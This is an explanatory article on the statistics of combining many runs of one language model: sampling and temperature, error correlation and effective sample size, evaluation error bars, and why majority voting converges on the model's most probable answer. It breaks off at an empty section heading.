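# How to combine the answers of many copies of one AI model

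## What happens when one model is asked the same question many times?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies. Because the weights are a file, an operator can load them many times and ask every instance the same question. Each running instance is a *copy* of the model, and one copy's answer to one question is a *run*. An operator who collects a thousand runs usually wants a single answer from them.

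The usual ways to combine many answers into one, such as voting or averaging, come from the study of human groups like juries, committees and panels of forecasters. People in these groups have read different things and make different mistakes, whereas copies of a model share all their training. How well the methods work for copies is mostly a statistical question. It is also a philosophical question when the number of copies depends on the fact in dispute, because a copy then has to reason about which copy it is.

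### How a run comes about

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, uses a toy customer-service model as an example. The model has four possible next tokens, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Every column below uses these same scores, and only the temperature (T), a setting that the operator chooses, changes.

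| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Separate software, called the decoder, then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which operators usually arrange by setting the temperature to zero, or it can sample. When sampling at temperature 1, the toy model escalates the case about one time in five. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations, but most of the plausible ones differ only in wording. Adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that end in "yes", and of all those that end in "no", gives a probability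 distribution over answers, say 0.7 and 0.3. Nobody can compute that sum directly for a long answer, but the distribution still exists, and each run is one draw from it. The most probable answer is called the *modal answer*.

The most obvious reason two runs differ is sampling. Another is that many systems now search the web or query a database, and two copies searching separately may find different pages. The least obvious reason is that computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Hydari and Iqbal, following the company Thinking Machines Lab, attribute much of the variation that users see at temperature zero to this cause. If two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digits can flip which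 one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that results varied between identical runs even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Its tests included 20 runs over a set of 100 college mathematics questions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that accuracy can vary by double-digit percentages across such repeated runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures token probabilities on several kinds of graphics processor and finds that rounding has little effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. So numerical noise mostly changes answers on which the model was already split.

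### How little runs may differ

A model's short answers can vary very little from run to run. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used language models to guess how real Americans voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The voters were respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey (3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 people respectively). Each model received a person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and had to name one of the two main candidates. It answered five times for each person at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3 to 99.6 per cent of voters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, did so for 84 to 90 per cent.

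Claude was usually consistent even when it was wrong. In the 2020 data, its vote matched the one the respondent reported about 85 per cent of the time. About 780 votes were wrong, but its five runs disagreed for only about 20 voters. When Qi and colleagues cut the profile down to a single attribute, such as gender, Claude named the same candidate for a given group in all 20 repetitions, as if everyone in that group voted the same way.

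The 99 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for longer work, because the researchers capped Claude's answers at 60 tokens. A copy that writes pages of reasoning, or that acts through software tools, has many more points at which a single sampled token can change the rest of its work.

### Four cases of asking again

"Asking the model again" can mean four different things, and an extra answer is worth something different in each.

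In an *exact replay*, the second copy has the same weights, text, decoder and stream of pseudo-random numbers as the first, and the arithmetic runs in the same order. Its first token must therefore match the first copy's. Both copies then continue from the same text, so the second token must match too, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small model from 2019, twice with the same seed. On an ordinary processor, the two instances should write identical text even though both are sampling. A replay can confirm that the equipment works, but it provides no evidence about whether the answer is true.

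*Repeated runs of one prompt* use the same weights and text but fresh random numbers. This is the ordinary case, and it includes the five votes per profile in the election study. The answers may differ between runs, but no run receives new information about the world.

Repeated runs do add new information when the copies have seen different evidence, because each did its own web search or received its own documents. One copy may have found a page that settles the matter. Two answers may then differ because the copies read different things, a difference that new random numbers alone cannot produce.

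*Near-copies* are the same model under another prompt, or a sister model with largely shared training, and they can behave more alike than one would expect. In the 2020 data, Llama's votes under a substantially rewritten prompt matched its votes under the original prompt for 93.3 per cent of voters. Five runs of the original prompt all agreed for 84 to 90 per cent of voters. When they disagreed, they split four to one or three to two, so two runs picked at random would agree 60 or 40 per cent of the time. Overall, two runs of the original prompt therefore agreed for roughly 90 to 96 per cent of voters. The rewritten prompt may have changed few more votes than running the original again would have.

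### Verdicts, probabilities and scores

A copy can return a *verdict*, which is one option from a list, or a *probability report*, which is a number between 0 and 1 that it writes out as text. A probability report is easy to confuse with the share of runs that return a given verdict. Suppose ten runs all answer "yes" when asked whether a new bridge will open this year, and ten more, asked for the probability that it will, all write 0.7. The share of yes verdicts is 100 per cent and the reported probability is 70 per cent. These results are consistent, because "yes" is the right verdict if the opening seems more likely than not.

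The probabilities a model reports also vary between runs. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier, the same questions about future weather and politics five times each. The answers varied most when their average was near 50 per cent and least when it was near 0 or 100, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. The larger models' answers varied less.

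They also found errors that did not look like scatter. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of "B without A" must equal the probability of "A or B". The models' reports broke this rule in a consistent direction. One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths discuss is that each report mixes the underlying estimate θ with a fixed pull towards the middle, so that the average report is

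(nθ + β) / (n + 2β)

where n stands for the amount of internal sampling behind a report and β for the strength of the pull. With n = 10 and β = 1, an underlying 0.90 comes out at 0.83 on average. More runs would pin down the 0.83 more and more precisely, and would never recover the 0.90.

Suppose that, before consulting any model, an observer gives the bridge a 0.2 probability of opening. This is the *prior*. Expressed as *odds*, it is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Now a copy answers "yes". If the model has answered "yes" to 90 per cent of true claims and 15 per cent of false ones on past questions, the *likelihood ratio* of a yes is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. This is the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, and they can be added instead of multiplied. Here, about −1.4 for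 the prior plus 1.8 for the evidence makes 0.4. Once the outcome is known, the *Brier score* measures the forecast's error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bridge opened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the bridge opens. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

If a second copy also returns "yes" and its errors are independent of the first copy's, the odds rise by another factor of 6, to 9 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.9. Five such answers would bring the odds to 1,944 to 1, or a probability of 0.9995. If the four later answers are instead exact replays of the first, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.6. The observer cannot tell from the five answers alone which calculation applies.

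### Jurors and newspapers

The argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group decides between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

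If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The figure rises to about 75 per cent for eleven voters and about 98 per cent for 101, because the share of correct votes settles around 60 per cent as the group grows. Chance can easily push that share below one half in a group of eleven, but rarely does in a group of 101. By the same theorem, 101 voters who are each right only 40 per cent of the time are almost sure to choose wrongly.

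Copies of a model do not talk to one another and are all equally competent, but their errors can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that voters who never influence each other can go wrong together because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Copies share all of their training. Holding fixed everything the voters share can restore independence, and this works unusually well with copies, because runs of one model on one prompt and one question with fresh random numbers are independent draws. But the jury theorem also assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and a model that is right on most questions may be wrong far more often than not on this particular one.

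If five runs were independent and each was right 85 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time. In the election study's 2020 data, a single run of Claude was right for 84.7 per cent of voters, and the majority of five runs was right for 84.8 per cent. Llama, whose runs varied more, went from 85.1 to 85.8 per cent.

A remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein fits these numbers better than Condorcet's theorem does. In §265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (published in the original German by the Wittgenstein Project), he considers someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks his memory by picturing the timetable. The picture cannot confirm the memory unless something else can test the picture, because justification "consists in appealing to something independent" (English translation quoted in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical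 Investigations*). Wittgenstein compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it prints is true.

The newspaper comparison is exact for replays but slightly understates the value of repeated runs. A second run can correct an error that came from an unlucky draw, but not one that the model makes consistently. The mix of these two kinds of error varies by task, and statisticians measure it by the error correlation, the degree to which two runs go wrong on the same questions. The lower this correlation, the closer the copies are to independent jurors.

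## Are many copies many sources or one?

Whether many copies count as many sources depends on what the observer wants to know. Each new run adds evidence about what the model tends to answer. But a thousand runs may give little more evidence about the truth than one run does, because copies tend to go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The more of the model's error the runs share, the less each extra run helps in finding the right answer.

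### The parts of an error

Suppose a model estimates quantities, and let its error be the estimate minus the true value. The error of run k on question j is then a sum:

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the overall bias, the average error over all questions and runs. The *item-level error* c_j is the model's average error on question j minus μ (statisticians call a test question an "item"). Item-level errors average to zero over the whole set of questions, but any one of them can be large. The *residual* u_jk is the remaining error specific to a single run, and it averages to zero over many runs of the same question.

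Averaging N runs of question j leaves μ and c_j exactly as they were, because both occur in every run. Only the residual changes: the average of N residuals takes its place. To find the expected squared error, square the new sum and average it over questions and runs. The products of different terms drop out, since c_j averages zero over questions and the residuals average zero on each question. Averaging N independent residuals divides their variance by N, which leaves

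expected squared error = μ² + A + B/N

where A is the variance of the item-level errors across questions and B is the average variance of the residuals on a question. As N grows, B/N shrinks towards zero and the error approaches μ² + A. That sum is a floor.

For example, suppose a model answers four questions, with errors measured in powers of ten, so that +1 means ten times too high. Its average errors on the four are +1.0, −0.6, +0.8 and −0.4, and each run's error is equally likely to be 0.5 above or below that question's average. Then μ is 0.2, A is 0.5 and B is 0.25. The expected squared error is 0.79 for one run, 0.59 for the average of five runs and 0.54 for the average of a thousand. On the first question, the thousand-run average is almost exactly ten times too high.

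Taking the median does not help, and neither does a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme answers before averaging. If every run's error goes up by one, so does the median's. When the residuals are lopsided, the median settles at a slightly different level from the mean, but it still includes the full item-level error. To get below the floor, an operator has to change the model or its prompt, or use information from outside the runs, such as the true answers to similar questions.

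### The effective number of runs

The *effective number of runs*, N_eff, is the number of independent runs that would be as accurate as N dependent ones. "Independent" here means that each run would bring its own item-level error as well as its own residual, as if every answer came from a different model, equally error-prone but wrong on different questions. The average of M such runs has variance (A + B)/M, whereas the average of N copies has variance A + B/N. The bias term μ² is the same in both cases and can be left out. Writing ρ for A/(A + B) and setting the two variances equal gives

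1/M = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

and therefore

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The ratio ρ is the correlation between the errors of two runs. Across questions, the only varying part the two errors share is c_j, so their covariance is A, and each has variance A + B.

| Error correlation ρ | N_eff of 5 runs | N_eff of 30 runs | N_eff of 1,000 runs | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 7.69 | 9.91 | 10 |
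| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, the last 970 runs add only about two independent ones.

Survey statisticians call the divisor 1 + (N − 1)ρ the design effect, following Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s, and use it when they have interviewed several people in the same household or street. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for answers that are either right or wrong. If each of N runs is right with probability p, each has variance p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The share of correct runs then has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. This variance measures how much the share fluctuates, not how accurate a majority vote is.

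The formula also assumes that every run's errors have the same variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that otherwise the formula doesn't give the variance of a plain average. Runs of one model under one prompt meet this condition automatically, but panels of different models often don't.

### Independent on one question, correlated across many

Suppose a model's average answer to some question is a hundred times too high, and we run it twice. An observer who already knew the average error would learn nothing about the second run's error from the first run's, and could simply correct the answer. Anyone else who learns that the first run was a hundred times too high should expect the second to be about as far off.

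People disagree about whether a thousand runs are independent draws or one source repeated because they hold different things fixed. The runs are independent draws on any fixed question, but they are nearly one source repeated when you don't know the question's answer. Their errors are correlated across questions because the runs share the same weights and prompt.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of dependence on the same data. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. Their main set had 529 questions, with true answers from 10^−29 to 10^90, half of them between about 60 and about 40,000,000. Fifteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gave 2.51 million answers before seeing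 any others, roughly 350 per model per question. The models had between 3 and 72 billion weights and ran at temperature 0.4.

The researchers grouped the runs into teams of 2 to 30 copies of one model and averaged each team's estimates on the logarithmic scale, so that an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. On a fixed question, the residuals of two teammates had correlations between −0.010 and +0.032, as independent sampling should produce. Across questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a median correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, thirty runs provide as much information as 1.10 independent runs.

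### What thirty copies gained

Single runs did badly on these questions, so there was a lot of error that averaging could remove. Depending on the model, a run came within a factor of about three of the truth on 12 to 34 per cent of questions and was off by a factor of more than 100 on 30 to 63 per cent. Averaging the answers of a team of thirty removed a median of 1.7 per cent of the error, and 5.4 per cent in the best case. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the team was no better than a single run.

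For comparison with that 1.7 per cent, Fortuna and Bertalanič took the same runs and gave each error a random sign, which removed the errors' common direction without changing their sizes. Averaging thirty of these unbiased draws would have cut the error by 74 to 79 per cent. They also assembled artificial teams by drawing at random from a model's many answers to the same question. The real teams did almost exactly as well, with a median difference of 0.005 powers of ten. If hidden dependence between teammates had made averaging less effective, the artificial teams should have done better.

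An N_eff of 1.10 implies that averaging reduces the variance of the error by about 9 per cent, whereas the 1.7 per cent figure is the reduction in absolute error. The study mainly uses absolute error, capped at five powers of ten, because a few answers were extremely far off (the worst by 142 powers of ten). Averaging reduces absolute error only when the runs fall on both sides of the truth. Two runs that are off by +1 and +3 have an average absolute error of 2, and their mean is also off by 2. If they were off by +1 and −3, their mean would be off by only 1. Copies that share a large error are mostly on the same side of the truth, so averaging them does little to reduce the absolute error.

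Part of the shared error is that all fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching near two million. But this pattern accounted for a median of only 17 per cent of A. Fitting a straight line from the model's estimates to the true answers on nine tenths of the questions, then applying it to the rest, removed the overall bias but left A almost unchanged (a median change of +0.5 per cent). A correction based only on the estimate can't distinguish a quantity that is truly large from one that the model has overestimated.

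The numbers don't establish why the models err together on particular questions. Similar training text, badly worded questions or mistakes in the answer key could each produce the pattern. An audit flagged possible mistakes in the key for 29 of the 529 questions. Removing those questions lowered the average shared error per question by only about 5 per cent, so the key is not the main source.

On 500 questions from American school science competitions, the median correlation was 0.887 and thirty copies gained 1.0 per cent. A third set had fifteen questions about the number of objects in a container, with answers between 13 and 382. On this set, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a correlation of only 0.19, compared with 0.84 on the main set. Its thirty runs were worth 4.5 independent ones, and averaging them cut its error by 21.7 per cent. With so few questions, the exact values mean little, but the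 contrast suggests that ρ depends on the prompt and the kind of question as well as the model.

The figure of 0.906 can't be applied to stronger systems without a new measurement. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no closed or frontier models, switched reasoning modes off, and capped answers at 1,024 tokens. Eleven of the fifteen models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the researchers treat the four larger ones as a check on consistency rather than as evidence about scale. Longer reasoning could raise B, and it may also lower A by correcting mistakes that the smaller models repeat every time.

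### Debate, higher temperature and mixed teams

Letting the copies argue brought their answers closer together but did little to reduce their shared error. In two further rounds, each copy saw its teammates' answers and could revise its own. Within teams of five, the typical spread between estimates fell by 93 per cent. For twelve of the fifteen models, at least three of the five copies ended on the same number for at least half the questions. The median change in A was −0.9 per cent. Debate and averaging together removed 2.1 per cent of a single run's error, and required generating fifteen answers instead of one.

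In a second batch of data, Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies revise their answers without seeing any teammates' answers. The gain was at least as large as when copies saw them, so it probably came from the extra pass over the problem. Revising alone widened the spread between copies from 0.22 to 0.43 powers of ten, whereas seeing teammates' answers narrowed it to 0.05. In 22.5 per cent of the same-model teams in these rounds, a software fault showed a copy a garbled version of a teammate's number, but leaving those teams out made hardly any difference.

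Raising the temperature makes copies disagree more without making their average more accurate. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 nearly doubled B. The error correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.89, and the N_eff of ten runs rose from 1.05 to 1.11. The error of the ten-run average barely changed, from 2.128 to 2.126 powers of ten. N_eff compares a team with a single run under the same settings, so an operator can raise it by making the single run worse. Across the four models in this test, changing the temperature altered team error by at most about 1 per cent.

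Mixing five different models of similar accuracy cut error by 6.6 per cent compared with the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers scored was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

### Experts who have read the same things

Decision theorists found the same ceiling for human experts. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled a decision-maker who consults several experts whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that dependent experts are worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds on that number as "remarkably low". When all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, the best way to combine their answers is a plain average, and the equivalent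 number is again N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), so no other choice of weights would raise the ceiling.

*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a later note on their formula, calculates how much each additional expert adds when the experts are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the second expert adds a third as much as an independent expert would, the third adds a sixth, and the fourth adds a tenth. A decision-maker consulting real experts can look for someone with different training or access to different facts, and can give more weight to whoever has the better record, but neither is possible with copies of one model given the same prompt.

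Asking one person twice is a closer human parallel. In a study reported in 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. Overall, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Averaging helped more in another group, who gave their second guesses three weeks later. Averaging guesses from two different people still helps more than averaging one person's two guesses.

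Waiting between guesses may help people partly because they forget their first answer, which would otherwise influence the second. A copy never saw the other copies' answers, so it starts with nothing to forget, as a person ideally would after three weeks, and a delay would add nothing. But both the person and the copy keep their knowledge, including any errors in it.

### When averaging copies pays

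Combining runs gave a much better result on a different kind of task, judging other models' answers. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used commercial models as the judges. Each of 1,753 test cases had one good response and three worse ones. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and its pick was the response with the highest score. With a single run per response, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the good response in 71.7 per cent of cases. Averaging the scores from eight runs raised this to 81.5 per cent. Reasoning was again switched off, and the temperature was 1.0.

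The gain is larger partly because the judge only has to rank the four responses. If the model scores all of them two points too high, the ranking doesn't change. The gain also depends on the scoring rule, because Lail and Markham counted every tie as a failure and whole-number scores tie often. Ties occurred in 20.4 per cent of cases with one run, against 4.5 per cent with eight. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every tie was between the good response and one other. Breaking ties with a coin toss would then have raised the single run to about 82 per cent and the eight-run average to about 84, leaving a gap of only about 2 points. The true effect of averaging is presumably between 2 and 10 points.

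Weaker judges gained more from repeated runs. Eight runs added 14.4 points for the mid-sized version of the model and 19.1 for the smallest. At every size, three runs gave most of the gain.

### Measuring the correlation

An operator can estimate ρ in a pilot by running the model several times on each question in a set with known answers. The questions are similar to the ones that matter, and the prompt is the one that will be used later. The calculation takes four steps.

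1. Compute the error of every run, and the average error on each question.
2. For each question, compute the variance of its runs' errors (dividing by the number of runs minus one). The average of these variances over all questions estimates B.
3. Compute the variance of the question averages, V. With K runs per question, these averages still contain some leftover scatter, worth B/K. Subtracting it gives A = V − B/K.
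4. Divide: ρ = A / (A + B).

If a pilot with five runs per question gives V = 0.55 and B = 0.25, then A is 0.55 − 0.25/5 = 0.50 and ρ is 0.67, the same as in the four-question example above. The average of all the errors estimates μ.

For verdicts, the error is 1 when a run is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the steps stay the same. Qi and colleagues' 2020 election data can illustrate this, with each voter as one question. Claude's runs split on about 20 of the 5,141 voters. A four-to-one split has a variance of 0.2 and a three-to-two split 0.3, so B is about 0.001. At 84.7 per cent accuracy, the total variance is 0.847 × 0.153, or about 0.13, so ρ is about 0.99. By the same calculation, the correlation for Llama is between 0.6 and 0.85. Unlimited runs would be worth about 1.01 independent runs for Claude and between 1.2 and 1.6 for Llama.

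An operator can estimate B from runs without known answers, but those runs give no information about A, so some labelled questions are needed. The number of questions matters far more than the number of runs on each. Two runs per question are enough to estimate B, but a pilot of ten questions gives only ten readings of the item-level error. To estimate the uncertainty in N_eff, an operator can draw a new set of questions at random from the pilot, allowing repeats, recompute N_eff, and do this many times. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judge models was worth about two, and used this resampling method 10,000 times over 1,000 questions.

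Some mistakes can badly distort a pilot's results. In part of the Fermi data, different batches of runs had used different prompts, and teammates always shared a prompt. Their errors therefore appeared correlated even on a fixed question, by up to 0.65 for one model. A few questions with enormous errors can also dominate the variances, so Fortuna and Bertalanič capped errors before computing A and B. And a low ρ may simply mean that the runs have become erratic. When the researchers had models list factors for a calculator to multiply, ρ in a mixed group of models fell from 0.56 to 0.19, but the team's error rose by half a power of ten. A change of method deserves credit for reducing shared error only if A falls and the combined answer improves.

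### How many runs to buy

Averaging can reduce only B, and averaging N runs reduces it to B/N. Averaging two runs therefore gives half of the possible gain, five runs give four fifths and ten give nine tenths, whatever ρ is. This agrees with the judging study, where most of the gain came from the first three runs.

Going from N runs to N + 1 lowers the expected squared error by B / (N(N + 1)). If one unit of squared error costs the operator v and a run costs r, the next run is worth buying as long as vB / (N(N + 1)) is greater than r. The best number of runs is therefore close to √(vB/r). With B = 0.25 and a loss of $10 per unit, the operator should buy eleven runs at 2 cents each, but only four at 20 cents each.

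A does not appear in this rule. It doesn't affect the value of the next run, but it does affect whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. Six of the models in the Fermi study were tested with two prompts, one asking for a quick estimate and the other asking the model to break the quantity into factors and keep track of units. The second prompt reduced the error of a single run by 0.20 powers of ten, while going from one run to thirty reduced the same six models' error by about 0.04 on average. In the judging study, adding one sentence telling the judge what to look for added 3.0 points at almost no cost. Eight runs of the full-sized model cost five times as much as one, rather than eight, because the provider charges for the prompt only once. Lail and Markham also found that eight runs of the mid-sized model beat one run of the full-sized model, 79.2 per cent to 71.7, at 1.2 times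 the price.

### Why 20,000 answers can be worth 60

Repeated runs can also mislead an evaluator who is measuring how good the model is. Suppose the evaluator asks 20 questions a thousand times each, and half of the 20,000 answers are right. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the 50 per cent score would be √(0.25/20,000), or 0.35 percentage points, and the usual 95 per cent interval would run from about 49.3 to 50.7.

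Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this is wrong. The evaluator usually wants to know how the model would do on questions of this kind in general, and the 20 are a sample of those. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the model's chance of being right on a question, which varies between questions, and σ² is the variance of single answers around that chance. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. Two runs per question instead of one then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

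Under the same assumption, the evaluator's 20 questions with a thousand runs each give a standard error of 6.5 points. The interval runs from about 37 to 63, which is about 18 times as wide as in the first calculation. The error correlation is (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6), or one third, so a thousand runs of one question are worth about three independent answers, and all 20,000 runs are worth about 60.

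The remedy is to average the runs of each question first and then compute the standard error from the 20 averages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recommends the same and uses the ecological term for pooling repeated answers, pseudoreplication. It also warns that clustered error bars tend to be too narrow with fewer than about 50 independent groups, so even the corrected interval from 20 questions may be too narrow. Sometimes the questions themselves come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and then the passage is the independent unit. On a reading test with real models, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

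Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop the runs from scattering. In his example, the model would then always be right on a question it used to get right 60 per cent of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40 per cent of the time. Var(x), the variance between questions, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The scatter between runs has become differences between questions, which more runs can't average away.

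For a fixed total number of answers, spreading them over more questions is always better, if suitable questions are available. However, labelled questions are often expensive. On a fixed budget, the number of runs per question that measures an average score most precisely is √((B/A) × (cost of a question / cost of a run)). If ρ is 0.9, labelling a question costs $5 and each run costs 1 cent, the best number is about seven.

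The thousand runs per question do give a precise answer in one case, when the 20 questions are the only ones the model will ever have to handle. The only uncertainty left is then the scatter between runs, which in the example gives the average score a standard error of 0.3 points.

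## What does a vote among copies converge to?

Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, such as yes or no, a multiple-choice letter, or the exact solution to an equation. For these, operators usually take a plurality vote, which returns the most frequent answer. Averaging leaves the model's shared error on a question unchanged, but a vote over many runs can make a wrong result either very unlikely or nearly certain. With enough runs, the vote is almost sure to return the model's most likely answer, so it is right on questions where that answer is correct and wrong on the rest.

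### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the procedure its usual name, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The prompt contains a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (a *chain of thought*). The operator samples many chains for the same question, and a short program extracts the final answer from each, such as the number after "The answer is". The operator then takes the most frequent answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

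Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because a problem usually has several correct solutions that all end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to end in different wrong ones. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5 per cent with one chain and 74.4 per cent with the vote. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, voting raised its score by only 1.7 points.

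The single chain in this comparison came from always taking the most probable next token. That method can miss the most probable answer, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it, and each of those chains may be improbable. When many chains are sampled, each answer's share of the votes estimates that sum.

### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

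Suppose a question has a finite list of possible answers, and the model returns answer a with probability p(a). Let m be the most probable answer, and let g be the difference between p(m) and the probability of the second most probable answer.

1. Runs with fresh random numbers are independent draws on a fixed question. By the law of large numbers, the share of runs that return each answer approaches that answer's probability.
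2. After enough runs, every share is therefore within less than g/2 of its probability, and stays there.
3. The share of m is then above p(m) − g/2. Every other share is below the runner-up's probability plus g/2, which is the same number.
4. So m has the most votes, and keeps them however many runs the operator adds.

The vote converges to m, whether or not m is correct, unless two answers tie exactly for the highest probability. In that case g is zero and the vote never settles between them. Without a tie, the chance that the vote is right on a given question tends to 1 if the modal answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The vote's average accuracy over a set of questions therefore tends to the share of questions whose modal answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the *modal ceiling* in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

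The law of large numbers doesn't say how many runs are enough. For that, let p be the probability of the right answer and r the probability of one particular wrong answer, with p greater than r. Score each run +1 if it returns the wrong answer, −1 if it returns the right one, and 0 otherwise. The wrong answer can tie or win only if the total score is at least zero. For any positive number t, the quantity e^(t × total) is at least 1 whenever that happens, so the probability of its happening is no greater than the expected value of the quantity, which is

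(1 − p − r + r·e^t + p·e^(−t))^N

The choice e^t = √(p/r) makes the bracket as small as possible, and it becomes 1 − (√p − √r)². Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance that this wrong answer ties or wins is at most e^(−N(√p − √r)²). Adding up these chances for all the wrong answers, with probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, gives

chance that the vote is right ≥ 1 − Σ_k e^(−N(√p − √r_k)²)

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound and a matching one for the opposite case. If some wrong answer has a probability r greater than p, the chance that the vote is right is at most e^(−N(√r − √p)²). Both bounds shrink exponentially with the number of runs N, but the rate depends on the gap between the two leading answers and can be very slow when that gap is small.

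### Winning with 30 per cent of the runs

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30 per cent of runs and each of seven wrong answers in 10 per cent. The right answer is the most common one, even though the model is usually wrong. A vote of three runs, with ties broken at random, is right 34 per cent of the time. By the bound above, a vote of a hundred runs is right at least 96 per cent of the time.

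Now suppose that 40 per cent of the runs give the same wrong answer. A single run is still right 30 per cent of the time, but a vote of a thousand runs is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With a hundred runs, the right answer could still win, since the bound guarantees only that it wins less than half the time.

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves that the success rate of a single run never determines the result of a plurality vote when there are three or more options. Suppose there are three options and each run picks the right one 40 per cent of the time. By Liu's formulas, a three-run vote is right 35.2 per cent of the time if all the errors fall on one wrong option, and 42.4 per cent if they divide equally between two. As the number of runs grows, these accuracies approach 0 and 100 per cent. Condorcet's jury theorem requires each voter to be right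 more than half the time, but that requirement is specific to questions with two options. With more options, a large vote will settle on the right answer as long as single runs give it more often than they give any one wrong answer.

### How more votes can help and then hurt

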